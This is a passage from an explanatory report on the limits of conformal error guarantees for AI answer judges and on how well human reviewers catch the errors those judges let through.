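The guarantee holds only if the labelled answers and the live ones come from the same mixture of cases. According to Badshah and colleagues, any change to the task, the generator or the judge breaks this condition, and the developer must then set the line again with new labels. On PopQA, with a 10% target, the judge could decide 89% of one generator's answers and 4% of the other's, so a line chosen for the first would probably let through far too many errors on the second. A related method, conformal risk control, has the same condition. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) adds a second, that the measured loss must never increase as the judge refers more cases.

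Even when the mixture is stable, the guarantee covers less than it may seem to:

- It limits the average over all decided cases, so the error rate on one topic can be much higher.
- It counts false acceptances and false rejections together. If a generator is wrong 4% of the time, a judge that confidently accepts everything meets a 5% target and catches no errors. A developer who mainly fears false acceptances should set a separate target for accepted answers.
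- It is only as good as the labels. Badshah and colleagues had a small language model compare answers with reference answers, so their guarantee concerns agreement with that model.
- The proof covers a line fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of lines for the best one. The paper offers a stricter version that allows for this search.

The method also needs the judge's output probabilities, which many providers do not supply. It cannot refer an answer to a person when the judge assigns a high probability to a wrong verdict.

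### Whether people catch the rest

In a referral system, people see only the cases that the system sends them, so they can miss mistakes that developers often say people will catch. If reviewers check only what the example judge rejects, they may restore some true answers, but they never see the 10 false answers in every 1,000 that it accepted.

Having people read every accepted answer would not solve this either. In Cecil and Freedman's medical study, an individual annotator found only about 20% of the errors. At that rate, a reader would find about 2 of the 10 false answers, and the reading would take about 60 hours at four minutes per answer.

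Seeing a machine's answer first can make people less accurate. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments that Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. Those who received AI advice that was often wrong gave correct answers a third as often as those without it, and were more than twice as confident. The effect of a judge's verdict could be smaller. The participants relied on memory, while a reviewer with the source open can look for the answer. The advice also gave them an answer to the question, while a judge's verdict is a yes or no on someone else's answer.

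Fluent false text can also escape notice when nobody labels it as correct. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which people were more inclined to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A tool for checking its claims made them more sceptical. But only about half of people use such a check, according to *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment.

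Warnings are also easy to miss. In a German experiment on nutrition advice, only about 42% of people whose text carried an "AI-generated" label reported that the text had mentioned a source (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Readers could miss a small "unverified" label on an answer in the same way.

A machine's comments can still help reviewers, as they did in Cecil and Freedman's study, so a sensible compromise is to have reviewers read the claim and its source, record their own verdict, and only then see the judge's. The developer can also mix answers with known labels into the queue to measure the reviewers' error rates. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 known false answers, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%, which may be no better than the judge's.
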